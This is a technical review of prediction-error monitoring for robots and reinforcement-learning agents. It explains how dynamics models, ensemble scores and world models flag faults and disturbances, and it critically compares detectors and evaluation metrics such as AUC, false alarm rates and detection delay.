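# Prediction error as a trigger for safe behaviour in robots and learned agents

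## How a robot can use its own prediction errors as a warning

Prediction-error monitoring supervises a robot while it works. A model predicts what the robot's sensors will report a moment later, and software compares the prediction with the actual readings. The two never match exactly, but when they differ by much more than usual, something about the robot, the object it is handling or its surroundings has probably changed. The robot can then stop, slow down or call a person. Control engineers were working on the basic method by about 1970, for machines whose physics they could write down as equations. Researchers have since applied it to robots that learn their behaviour from data, for which nobody has such equations or a full list of what might go wrong.

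### The loop, followed through a cup handover

For *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues filmed six people handing a cup to a robot arm, twelve times each. The robot grasps the cup, sets it on top of another object, picks it up again and gives it back. In one run, the person held the cup slightly off the expected position, the grasp failed and the robot dropped it. Their detector compresses the current video and joint readings, reconstructs them, and scores the reconstruction error. It doesn't forecast anything, but the handover is a convenient example for explaining a detector that does.

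Several times a second, the robot reads its cameras, joint sensors and force sensors. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into the next action, selects an action, in this case closing the fingers. A second piece of software, the dynamics model, uses the same observation and action to predict the next readings. It predicts that the fingers will stop at about the width of a cup and that the grip force will rise. After the fingers close, the monitor subtracts the predicted readings from the real ones and combines the differences into a single number, the anomaly score. If the score is below a threshold, the robot continues to the next step. If it is above, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot switches to its fallback, which here might mean holding still with the fingers open.

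Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, give the loop in a compact form. With $s_t$ for the state at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $f_\theta$ for the dynamics model, the prediction is

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $h(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) \geq \tau$, where $h$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold. The preparation is simple too. They run the finished policy on its normal task for 50 episodes, fit the model to 90 percent of the recorded steps and keep the rest for setting the threshold.

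This method uses no recordings of failures. That is its main appeal, because failures are rare and the next one may not look like any of the previous ones. A monitor that has only processed successful runs can still react to a dropped object. In one run shown in *Foresight* (2026), a robot dropped a book halfway through a task, the predicted and observed states diverged, and the alarm went off before the run ended.

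### One comparison in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the model predicts a grip force of 8.0 newtons a tenth of a second after the fingers meet the cup, and the sensor reads 3.2. The prediction error is 4.8 newtons. Whether that is a lot depends on how far predictions usually miss, so suppose that across normal handovers the errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 newtons. A common score divides the error by this normal spread and squares the result:

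$$\left(\frac{3.2 - 8.0}{1.2}\right)^2 = 16$$

The monitor's threshold is 9, which corresponds to an error of three standard deviations, so it raises an alarm. A reading of 7.1 newtons would have scored about 0.6 and would not have triggered the alarm.

Now suppose the normal recordings covered everything from paper cups to full mugs, and the model predicts less accurately across that range, so the spread is 2.4 newtons. The same shortfall of 4.8 newtons then scores 4, which raises no alarm, although the cup still falls.

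The recipe is an old one. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, uses its many-sensor version, $\gamma^\top V^{-1} \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the list of prediction errors and $V$ the covariance expected of them if the model is right. He also describes the weakness in the mug example: the larger $V$ is, the harder it becomes to tell a right model from a wrong one. (Grip force itself is easy enough to record. An instrumented baton described in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) captures both people's grip during a handover at 120 readings a second.)

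### Why a learned policy needs a check from outside

A learned policy is a function fitted to examples, and it returns an action for any input of the right format. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for instance, the policy computes a commanded action at every time step from the observations and actions so far. The command doesn't indicate whether the input is familiar. An arm trained on cups will still reach for an upside-down wine glass, possibly at full speed. Haider and colleagues write that learned policies in general tend to produce unpredictable outputs far from their training conditions, without any sign of uncertainty.

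Such conditions are hard to avoid outside the laboratory. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) lists open-ended variability, drift away from the training data and small errors that compound. To handle these, Agia builds monitors around the policy instead of trying to make the policy flawless.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, argue that a dynamics model's errors can also reveal weaknesses in the policy, although the two are separate pieces of software. Their training method fits the policy and the world model (a learned dynamics model that can predict several steps ahead) at the same time and on the same data. They therefore assume that where the world model predicts badly, the policy probably lacks experience too. This assumption looks too strong as a general rule.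 In one test by Haider and colleagues, on a simulated cart that balances a pole, severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward (the number it was trained to maximise) by only 2 percent. Their detector still separated disturbed steps from normal ones almost perfectly, so an alarm would have interrupted a controller that was coping.

Prediction error can also fail as a warning because a good dynamics model can correctly predict a bad outcome. If the model has learned that a certain push topples a cup, the prediction error is close to zero when the policy makes that push and the cup topples.

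### Anomaly, failure and hazard

Three words therefore need separate meanings. An anomaly is a departure from normal operation. A failure is a task gone wrong. A hazard is a possible source of harm. They often arrive together, as when a person's hand is in an unusual place, the grasp fails and the fingers close on skin, but each can occur alone:

- A colleague walks through the background while the robot takes the cup. The camera images are unlike anything in the normal recordings, so this is an anomaly. The robot completes the task, and nobody is within its reach.
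- The robot sets the cup down neatly on the wrong one of two identical saucers. The task has failed, though the movements and forces were all ordinary.
- The cup holds boiling water, as it did in every training run, and each handover goes well. The hazard is there throughout, with no anomaly and no failure.

Published work often uses "failure" and "anomaly" interchangeably. Ribeiro and colleagues report 17 "failure cases" among their 72 recordings, and the kinds of event they list include the unexpected presence of another person as well as dropped cups and collisions. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, acknowledge that anomalies are hard to define and flag whatever differs from a set of good runs. In their simulated test, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot, and one of the four "failure modes" is a change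 in the block's colour from blue to orange, which may well disrupt a policy that works from images. A figure for "failure detection" may therefore measure the detection of anomalies, and a reader who cares about injuries has to check which events the researchers counted.

According to Domberg and Schildbach, a prediction error indicates only a deviation, and someone has to add knowledge of the task before it means anything for safety. They give the example of a car, where an error in the forward direction is fairly easy to correct, but a sideways error is more dangerous because the driver has no direct control over sideways motion. A monitor might therefore weight sideways errors more heavily.

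### Randomness in the world and gaps in the model

Predictions are wrong for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove. For example, a person handing over the same cup lets go slightly earlier or later each time, and the exact moment can't be predicted from what the sensors pick up, however many handovers are recorded. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data did not cover the case. A model trained only on recordings of paper cups may be wrong about a heavy steel flask, and more data of the right kind would reduce this uncertainty.

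Haider and colleagues handle the two with different tools. For randomness, each of their neural networks predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every sensor value, and training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term is half the score from the grip-force example. A network can shrink it by predicting a large variance, but that makes the first term grow, so a large variance lowers the sum only where outcomes vary widely. This does not help with gaps in the data, because the predicted variance for a steel flask is extrapolated from paper cups. They therefore train five such networks, each on a different random resample of the recordings. The five predictions should be similar where data are plentiful but can differ where data are missing, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of what the model has not learned.

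Ideally, the first kind of uncertainty would be included in the normal spread, and only the second would trigger an alarm. But a single prediction error doesn't separate the two. A grip force 4.8 newtons too low could come from an unusually hesitant giver or from an object that is new to the model, and that one reading isn't enough to tell which.

### How to judge a detector

The detection rate is the share of events needing an alarm that raised one. The false alarm rate is the share of normal operation that raised one, and it means little without its unit. Another invented detector checks ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm on one normal check in a thousand, which comes to 36 false alarms an hour. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of all trouble-free 30-second handovers would contain at least one false alarm. Errors in robot data tend to cluster in time, so the true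 share would be different, but a rate per time step can still give a very different impression of the same detector than a rate per run, which is what Ward and colleagues use.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to the alarm. Some of this delay can come from the system's design. Ribeiro and colleagues cut their video into clips of 32 frames at 15 frames a second, and a clip has no score until it is complete, so an event at the start of a clip isn't scored for about two seconds. That delay is tolerable for logging a dropped cup but far too long when a hand is caught in a gripper.

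All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more anomalies but also raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the plot as one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two groups without error, while 0.5 means that the score does no better than chance.

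Haider and colleagues tested their detector on four simulated control tasks. When they changed masses, forces or commands severely, by up to 100 percent, it reached AUCs between 0.85 and 0.96. With changes of about 1 percent, it scored between 0.47 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. They consider this acceptable because the policies earned practically the same reward with or without the small changes. That is reasonable for their benchmark, but the argument would be weaker for a robot working beside a person, because a reward for moving an object to a target may not include a penalty for bruising someone's finger.

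Some of the comparison methods fell well below 0.5, down to 0.23 on the cart and pole. Those methods score a moment by how rare it is in the recordings. Each episode begins with a short, normal movement into a stable position, which takes up little of the data, so the methods gave this opening higher scores than the disturbance.

AUC has a serious limitation because it summarises performance across all thresholds, while a working robot uses only one. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the detector had an AUC of 0.93. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that were correct (1.0 is perfect), was only 0.60 when the threshold was the largest error on normal validation data, and 0.83 when it was the average error. AUC also doesn't measure detection delay.

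### Where the idea came from

The method grew out of work on machines that have to keep running after a part breaks. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), Beard designed "detection filters" whose error signals indicate which sensor, actuator or part of the dynamics has changed. He showed that for linear systems, an engineer can always build a filter that detects any single failure in the part of the dynamics the sensors can observe. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) describes methods that include special failure-sensitive filters and statistical tests on a filter's one-step prediction errors, which control engineers call "innovations".

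Willsky later described two basic designs. The first uses a single filter that assumes nothing has changed, and a large residual (another name for the prediction error) is evidence against that assumption. The second runs several filters in parallel, each built on a different hypothesis about the machine, and selects the hypothesis whose filter predicts best. Both need a mathematical model of the machine, usually a linear one. Ward and colleagues argue that classical methods suit robots poorly because the assumptions behind them, including accurate dynamics models and independent noise, often don't hold for robots.

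Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, used prediction error to address a different problem, which is that the environment may change after the agent has learned it. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) describes an agent that keeps several partial models of its environment and creates, updates or selects among them according to how well they predicted recent observations. This closely resembles Willsky's bank of filters, except that the agent builds its models as it goes. Domberg and Schildbach credit this work as the first to use such errors to detect a mismatch between a learned model and a changing environment. When the agent detected a mismatch, it changed models and carried on learning, much as Beard's method rearranged the controller and kept the machine running. Domberg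 and Schildbach, writing about robots already in use, suggest an emergency stop instead.

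## Measuring the error of a learned dynamics model

A learned dynamics model should be trained on recordings of the policy it will later run alongside. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) explain in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for detectors of this kind, that an agent's own actions help determine what it observes next. For example, an arm that always approaches a cup from the left produces only recordings of approaches from the left. A model fitted to another policy's movements may be inaccurate in the states this arm visits most often.

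### From recordings to one error

Each recorded time step, or transition, consists of the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. A neural network is trained to predict $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and $a_t$. The transitions used to set the threshold must be kept out of training, because a network's errors are usually smaller on its training transitions than on new ones, and a threshold based on those smaller errors would be too low.

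In operation, there is an error to compute only after the robot has moved and its sensors have reported the new state. Haider and colleagues use the average squared difference over all the state variables:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\left(\hat{s}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of variables and $i$ counts through them.

The model bases its prediction on the action the policy commanded, which may not be the one the robot carried out. This is useful because if a motor sticks, the log still contains the intended command, so the model predicts the movement that should have followed, and the missing movement appears as an error.

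A weakness of the plain formula is that it mixes units. A joint speed that ranges over hundreds of degrees per second will swamp a position that ranges over a few centimetres. One remedy is to divide each squared difference by the variance that the network predicts for that variable:

$$\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\frac{\left(s_{t+1,i} - \mu_i\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This extends the score from the grip-force example to many variables, but $\sigma$ now comes from the network and can change from moment to moment. For the force sensor, $\sigma$ can be small while the arm moves through free air and larger when the fingers touch the cup. As with the mugs, too large a variance hides a real fault.

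### Five networks and a thousand samples

For their detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), Haider and colleagues train the networks with the variance-scaled error but compute the alarm score differently. The software draws 200 random samples from each of the five networks' predictions, which gives 1,000 possible next states. It computes the squared error $d_t$ for each and keeps the smallest, so that one accurate sample is enough to treat a transition as normal. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum worked best.

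Suppose all five networks for the invented gripper predict a force of 8.0 newtons with a standard deviation of 1.2. Many samples fall near a reading of 7.1 newtons, so the nearest one almost matches it and the score is close to zero. For a reading of 3.2 newtons, the lowest of 1,000 samples will typically be about 4.1, so the squared error is about 0.8. On a robot with 20 state variables, a sample has to be close to the reading on all of them at once, so an abnormal reading rarely has a sample that near.

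Haider and colleagues point out that, with enough samples, the minimum error would in theory approach zero even for abnormal transitions, although they did not observe this with 200 samples per network. When the five networks disagree, their samples spread out, and one is more likely to land near the observed outcome. Taking the minimum may therefore understate the error most in the situations where the model is most uncertain. In the one comparison Haider and colleagues plot, on HalfCheetah, the full ensemble still did better than a single network.

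They also tested a score that uses the probability of the outcome under the predicted distribution, which is a close relative of the variance-scaled error. On the cart and pole, with five state variables, it reached an AUC of 0.95 against 0.96 for the sampling method. On HalfCheetah, with 23, it reached 0.84 against 0.93. Their explanation is that with many variables even a normal outcome has a very low probability, and tiny errors can upset the estimate. (A score made only from the spread of the predictions, which needs no outcome, did worse than the sampling method on every task.)

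The tests behind these figures used HalfCheetah, the cart and pole, and two simulated arms, Reacher and Pusher. At a random moment in each episode, Haider and colleagues introduced a disturbance that lasted until the episode ended. They changed the body masses, scaled the actions, added an offset or noise to the actions, or pushed on one part of the robot.

Haider and colleagues compared their detector, which uses five networks, with simpler ones on severe disturbances. On the cart and pole, the policy copes even with these, so the pole hardly leaves its familiar positions. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest recorded states scored only 0.49 there, and 0.65 when it was also given the actions and next states, while their own detector scored 0.96. With a model that takes the action into account, a detector can pick up that a command had the wrong effect even when the policy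 corrects the result a moment later. On HalfCheetah, though, the nearest-neighbour detector with actions scored 0.93, the same as the five networks.

The one-step method detected slow sensor drift less reliably than random sensor noise. Its AUC was at least 0.99 for random noise on each of seven tasks, but only 0.57 for drift on the cart and pole and 0.65 for drift on HalfCheetah. This is probably because a prediction made from a slightly wrong reading is close to the next slightly wrong reading, so the one-step error stays small.

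### Predicting several steps ahead

Predicting further ahead gives such a discrepancy time to grow. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, had already built the benchmark that contains these sensor faults. Their main model is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. It predicts one step, uses that prediction as its next input and repeats this for up to 20 steps. Unlike Haider and colleagues' model, it does not receive the actions. The score is the average absolute difference between the observation and 40 predictions, eight from each of five networks.

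For each of seven simulated tasks, Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 normal runs and another 1,000 for each type of fault. They avoided faults that would make the robot fall over almost at once, because a fall is trivial to detect and they wanted warnings before one happened. Longer predictions improved the detection of sensor drift but made it harder to detect a sensor that suddenly reads zero, partly because the effect spread out over time.

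Changes in the physics, such as wind, different gravity or weaker motors, were harder to detect than sensor faults. Averaged over all the models Danesh and Fern tried, AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.83 for physics changes and between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults. The false alarm rate was around 10 percent of normal time steps, so a robot that checks ten times a second would have about one false alarm every second. Danesh and Fern write that the rate has to fall by orders of magnitude.

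Domberg and Schildbach used a complete world model. They trained the policy with DreamerV3, which lets it practise inside the world model's predictions. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running.

At each time step, an encoder compresses the current observation into an internal state. The policy selects an action, and the model predicts the next internal state. The policy then selects another action for that predicted state, and so on for 16 steps. A decoder converts every predicted state back into sensor readings $\hat{x}$, and the error is the average absolute difference over the whole horizon $n = 16$:

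$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|$$

A second error is computed in the same way for the reward. The policy chooses only the first action in the sequence from the real current state, and chooses the rest from predicted states. So when something pushes the robot and the policy reacts, the error also includes the effect of the changed actions.

The last term of the sum uses the reading $x_{t+16}$, so the error for time $t$ can't be fully computed until 16 steps later. At an illustrative rate of 20 readings a second, that is 0.8 seconds. Danesh and Fern describe the horizon as a lower limit on the detection delay. In their experiments, alarms from longer horizons typically came later by about the length of the horizon.

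This seems slightly too pessimistic as a strict limit for a sudden fault, because predictions that started before the fault are still incomplete when it happens. Suppose each step normally contributes an error of 0.4 and the fault raises it to 2.0. The first 16-step average to finish after the onset contains one affected step, so it rises only to 0.5. The average reaches 2.0 15 steps later, when every step in it is affected. A low threshold could therefore trigger an early alarm, but a high one would not trigger until most of the horizon had passed, during which the arm keeps moving and uses up stopping distance.

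### A walker, an elbow and a broomstick

Domberg and Schildbach ran their world model on several robots and changed something while each one was working.

The first was a simulated two-legged walker. For 500 steps it walked normally, with a smoothed observation error of 2 or less. After gravity was raised by 50 percent, the walker dropped to its knees, tried to get up and kept falling, and the observation error rose with each fall. The reward error also rose, because the walker no longer kept the posture and speed that earn reward. Some variables, such as torso height, differed visibly from their predictions, but the horizontal position of the right foot did not.

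In the second test, a simulated arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. At step 480, the researchers tripled the elbow's gear ratio, so the joint turned further for the same command. The lower arm began to oscillate and the ball bounced between the fingers. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0.

They also trained an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft using only images, and pushed the craft up and to the right during its descent. Subtracting the predicted image from the real one gave a heat map with bright areas where the craft was and where the model had predicted it would be. Later the craft drifted so far to the right that it disappeared from the predicted images.

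The only physical robot was a quadcopter weighing 600 grams, which flew from corner to corner of a square with an area of one square metre. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed it above 0.5. For the real flight, Domberg and Schildbach hit the drone with a broomstick. The trace was noisier than in simulation but had a clear peak at the blow, and it returned to its earlier level once the drone had steadied itself. The reward error fell slightly at that moment, although it had risen a little in simulation, because the reward depends on where the drone is relative to its next corner. One mismatch lasted through the whole flight: the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so its vertical speed lagged behind the prediction. That was an error in the simulation, and no fault had occurred. (Such errors had practical value all the same. While moving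 the agent from simulation to the real drone, they used them to find mistakes like flipped coordinate axes.)

These experiments show that a world model's error can respond to a physical disturbance, including one on real hardware, but not that the error makes a usable alarm. Domberg and Schildbach publish error traces but set no alarm threshold, report no detection rate and never use the error to stop a robot. They also write that they could not tell some of the changes from noise.

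The elbow test shows why a threshold might have been hard to find. During the first 100 steps, while the arm was finding and lifting the ball just as it had in training, the smoothed error peaked at around 1.5. The broken elbow later produced an error of about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have been triggered during the normal pick-up.

### What an average hides

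In many of the cases that Domberg and Schildbach could not tell from noise, some individual variables had changed noticeably, but the average hid this. They found that a global change such as stronger gravity tends to cause small errors in many variables, while a local one causes larger errors in a few. After the elbow fault, the readings for the elbow's speed, the ball and the fingertip sensors deviated from the predictions, but those for the base of the arm and the wrist hardly did.

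Averaging the error across variables can hide a failure in one of them. In a hypothetical robot with 20 variables, each variable normally has an absolute error of 0.1, so the average is also 0.1. If one joint fails and its error rises to 1.1, the average rises only to 0.15. The average would also be 0.15 if all 20 errors rose to 0.15, perhaps because the floor was slightly more slippery than usual. If the average normally fluctuates by 0.05, neither event stands out.

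Squaring the errors makes the failed joint easier to detect. The average squared error is normally 0.01, and it rises to 0.07 when the joint fails but only to about 0.02 when every variable is slightly off. The squared error used by Haider and colleagues is therefore more sensitive to a local fault than the absolute error used by Domberg and Schildbach, but it is also more sensitive to a single bad sensor reading.

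Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring single variables or small groups of them. This would preserve the local signal, but each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If 20 monitors each raise a false alarm on one normal check in a thousand, independently of one another, at least one will go off on about 2 percent of normal checks.

### A guarantee and a lighter detector

Later work has tried to improve on these scores in two ways. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, wanted a detection rate that a user can set in advance. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the new state and reconstruct it using the previous state as extra information. The score is the reconstruction error. The networks receive the new state as input, so this isn't strictly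 a prediction error, but it should be higher when the new state rarely followed the previous one in training.

Prashant and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, which compares new scores with scores from held-out normal runs. They state that the method guarantees a true positive rate of $1 - \delta$, where the user picks $\delta$. This claim needs care because the held-out runs contain no faults, so on their own they can't determine how many faults the detector will catch. Conformal prediction can normally use such runs to bound the false alarm rate.

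In the printed algorithm, the high detection rate comes from a low threshold. With $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the normal errors and raises an alarm if all five networks' errors are above it. But 95 percent of normal errors are above it too. If the five errors were independent, about 77 percent of normal transitions would set off the alarm, and the share would be higher if the errors rose and fell together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate. The guarantee also seems to depend on the networks reconstructing abnormal transitions no better than normal ones, and Mittag and colleagues warn in their benchmark that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct abnormal inputs very well.

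The detector does separate the two kinds of transition better than PEDM in their tests. On four simulated tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, it had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.81, against 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. The margin was 0.11 on a lunar lander but under 0.02 on a four-legged robot. (Their overall figures show a wider gap, but for their own detector these include a test of recognising rarely visited states, for which they give PEDM no score.)

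Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, question whether a detector needs a dynamics model. For each state variable, DEEDEE takes the last ten values and computes their mean and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the other nine. An isolation forest then scores how unusual this pair is, giving high scores to points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. DEEDEE averages the scores over all variables. It makes no predictions and ignores the actions. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM on the same recordings.

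DEEDEE also detected more than PEDM on some tests. In these, the noise was correlated over time, so one wrong reading tended to follow another, as with a failing sensor. DEEDEE had a higher AUC than PEDM in 23 of 24 such tests. Aljaafari and colleagues write that it won all of them, but their table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. For one type of correlated sensor noise on the Reacher arm, PEDM was at chance level while DEEDEE scored between 0.77 and 0.80.

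The order reverses on the disturbances that Haider and colleagues designed. These are the AUCs that Aljaafari and colleagues report for Reacher:

| Disturbance | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEEDEE, minor | DEEDEE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions scaled | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Noise on actions | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Offset on actions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Body mass changed | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
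| Outside force | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

PEDM performs much better on four of the five severe disturbances. If the concern is that a robot's commands no longer have their usual effect, the heavier model appears to justify the four minutes it takes.

DEEDEE scores about the same for a change of 1 percent as for a severe one, and on average slightly higher for the small change. The same happens on the Pusher arm, where it averages 0.85 for minor disturbances and 0.82 for severe ones. This is odd, because a detector that reacts to a disturbance should react more to a bigger one. Perhaps these scores partly measure something else.

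### Errors that rise and fall with the task

One candidate is the time within the episode, because a dynamics model isn't equally accurate throughout a task. Its errors may be small while an arm moves freely and larger during contact, as in the ball-lifting test, where the highest error came from a normal pick-up. Many studies start a fault partway through an episode, label the earlier steps normal and the later ones abnormal, and compute the AUC from those labels. If the errors tend to grow towards the end of every episode, the later steps will have higher scores whether or not the fault had any effect.

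Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether drift alone could make a detector appear to work. They took runs without any fault, labelled the steps after an imaginary fault onset as abnormal, and tested whether detectors could distinguish them from the earlier steps. Eight of 15 could, including PEDM and the new detector they were proposing. Since the runs contained no faults, this apparent success came from drift.

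To remove the effect, they compare each step of a disturbed run with the same step of an undisturbed run that starts from the same random seed, so the normal drift cancels out. In their earlier benchmark, a detector that looks for diverging trajectories had an AUC of 0.90 by the usual method and 0.54 by the matched one.

Prediction error performs much better. Across six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each, PEDM had a matched AUC of 0.917. An ordinary dynamics model with a single network and no sampling reached 0.911, so the thousand samples seem to bring only a modest gain for the computation they require. The new detector, which combines a model that predicts forwards with one that works backwards from the new state to the old, reached 0.958. But when Mittag and colleagues removed the backward model, they found no significant difference in AUC and the alarms came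 about two steps sooner, so they recommend the forward-only version.

Their best detector is therefore still a forward dynamics model, with two additions. The first corrects for drift. From undisturbed runs, they compute the normal mean $\mu(t)$ and spread $\sigma(t)$ of the raw score $i_t$ at each time step, and then use

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

In tests at medium fault strength with the two-model version, the first addition raised the AUC by only 0.009 compared with using one mean and spread for the whole episode, but it triggered the alarm 16 steps earlier. The second addition, which averages the score over the last 20 steps, raised the AUC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by four steps. The gain over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, where the two-model version scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

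In their pilot, which used a single policy and the usual labels, including the action in the model seemed to raise the AUC by 0.09. With the stricter method, which used matched steps and more policies, the gain was 0.01. They suggest that the gain was small because their policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the state already contains most of the information in the action. This need not contradict the large benefit on the cart and pole, where the disturbances were different.

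Haider and colleagues also labelled their steps in the usual way, so drift could have raised their AUCs for severe disturbances. Their minor disturbances, changes of only 1 percent, offer a rough check. The detector stayed close to chance level on them, so drift probably contributed little. DEEDEE's scores look more doubtful by the same reasoning, since they were just as high when almost nothing had changed. Mittag and colleagues did not include DEEDEE among their 15 detectors, so this remains a suspicion. The tests used by Aljaafari and colleagues may also be unreliable, because PEDM scored higher in them than in the earlier tests. On Pusher, they report AUCs of 0.8 for PEDM on four of the five minor disturbances, while Haider and colleagues reported an average of 0.58.

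All of the matched results come from simulation, and the fault always starts a third of the way through the planned episode. The main comparison covers four kinds of fault. Three are edits to recorded sensor data, and only the fourth, a stuck actuator, changed what the simulated robot did. At the chosen thresholds, the detectors raised alarms on about 5 percent of normal time steps, and the two-model version took 11 steps on average to respond to a fault.

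The correction for drift also relies on step 300 being roughly the same part of the task in every run. That is plausible for a robot that repeats a fixed cycle. In a handover, however, the person may hold out the cup after two seconds or after ten, so a profile based on the clock would compare grasping with waiting. The monitor would need a separate normal profile for each phase of the task and a reliable way to tell which phase the robot is in.

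## Warning scores that do not wait for the outcome

By the time a monitor can compute the prediction error for a grip, the robot's fingers may already have closed on someone's hand. The software can compute other scores before the robot moves, using the current observation, the planned action or the policy's internal computations. These scores measure how unfamiliar or uncertain the situation is. They give an earlier warning, but they can't use the best evidence, which is what actually happened.

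### Scores that are ready before the movement

An ensemble of dynamics models, like the five networks that Haider and colleagues trained, can supply a score as soon as the policy has chosen an action. This score, the ensemble disagreement, is the variance of the $M$ predictions $\mu_m$ around their average $\bar{\mu}$:

$$u_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m - \bar{\mu}\right)^2$$

Suppose five networks all predict a grip force between 7.9 and 8.1 newtons for a paper cup. For a steel flask, which was in none of the recordings they were trained on, they predict 5, 7, 8, 11 and 14 newtons. The variance is 10 for the flask and at most 0.01 for the cup, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the fingers close. But networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake, and then the variance stays low even though the predictions are wrong.

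The variance that a single network predicts can also serve as a score. It takes less computation, but it is not guaranteed to be large in an unfamiliar situation.

Both scores depend on the planned action, so a slow reach and a lunge can score differently in the same scene. Ribeiro and colleagues used reconstruction error on their cup handovers. That score does not depend on the planned action, because an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds only the current image or sensor readings.

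Density scores measure how rare an observation is. They usually work on features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, take the features $f$ from the last layer of the policy, compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the training data, and score each new observation by

$$(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

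This is the formula Willsky applied to prediction errors, applied here to features. A monitor called FAIL-Detect instead fits a generative model to the features of successful runs. Its score, logpZO, is high for features that are unlikely under the model.

An ordinary observation can still be a sign of failure, though. The paper on *Foresight* gives the example of an object resting on a table, which is normal before a grasp, a sign of a missed grasp after a lift, and correct again after the robot has put the object down. Agia tested the opposite case, in which an unusual observation does not lead to failure, by simulating two mobile robots closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy still succeeded in 41 percent of the runs, but three detectors based on feature similarity raised an alarm in nearly all of those successful runs.

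### Two scores from one world model

Ward and colleagues compared predictive uncertainty with prediction error by computing both from the same world model on the same runs. Their two-armed robot plugs in cables in a data centre. Most of its failures are dropped cables.

The world model uses NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained network that compresses camera images into small grids of numbers. Because the tokenizer already handles the images, the world model has only about 570,000 trainable parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as the other learned detectors in the comparison. Its input is a short history of images from the gripper cameras, 52 readings from the robot's own body and 41 motor and gripper commands. For every number in the next compressed image, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The uncertainty score is the average of these standard deviations. The prediction error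 is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual compressed image, which is available one step later.

The researchers trained the model on successful runs only, using 83 of them for training and validation. The runs lasted between 18 seconds and three minutes. To get one number per run, they smoothed the score over 50 time steps and took its highest value. They set the threshold so that about 85 percent of held-out successful runs would stay below it. They split 14 such runs in half at random 32 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

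Each test therefore had only 16 runs, seven successful and nine failed. Averaged over the 32 splits, the uncertainty classified 92.0 percent of the runs correctly and the prediction error 87.9 percent. The gap of 4.1 percentage points is about two-thirds of one run. Both figures varied by 6.4 points either way from split to split, so their ranges overlap. The nine failed runs were the same in every test, so new failures could change the result by more than that. On successful runs, the uncertainty was right 87.9 percent of the time and the prediction error 88.3 percent, so either would have raised a false alarm in about one successful run in eight. The difference came from the failed runs, where the uncertainty was right 95.1 percent of the time and the prediction error 87.5 percent.

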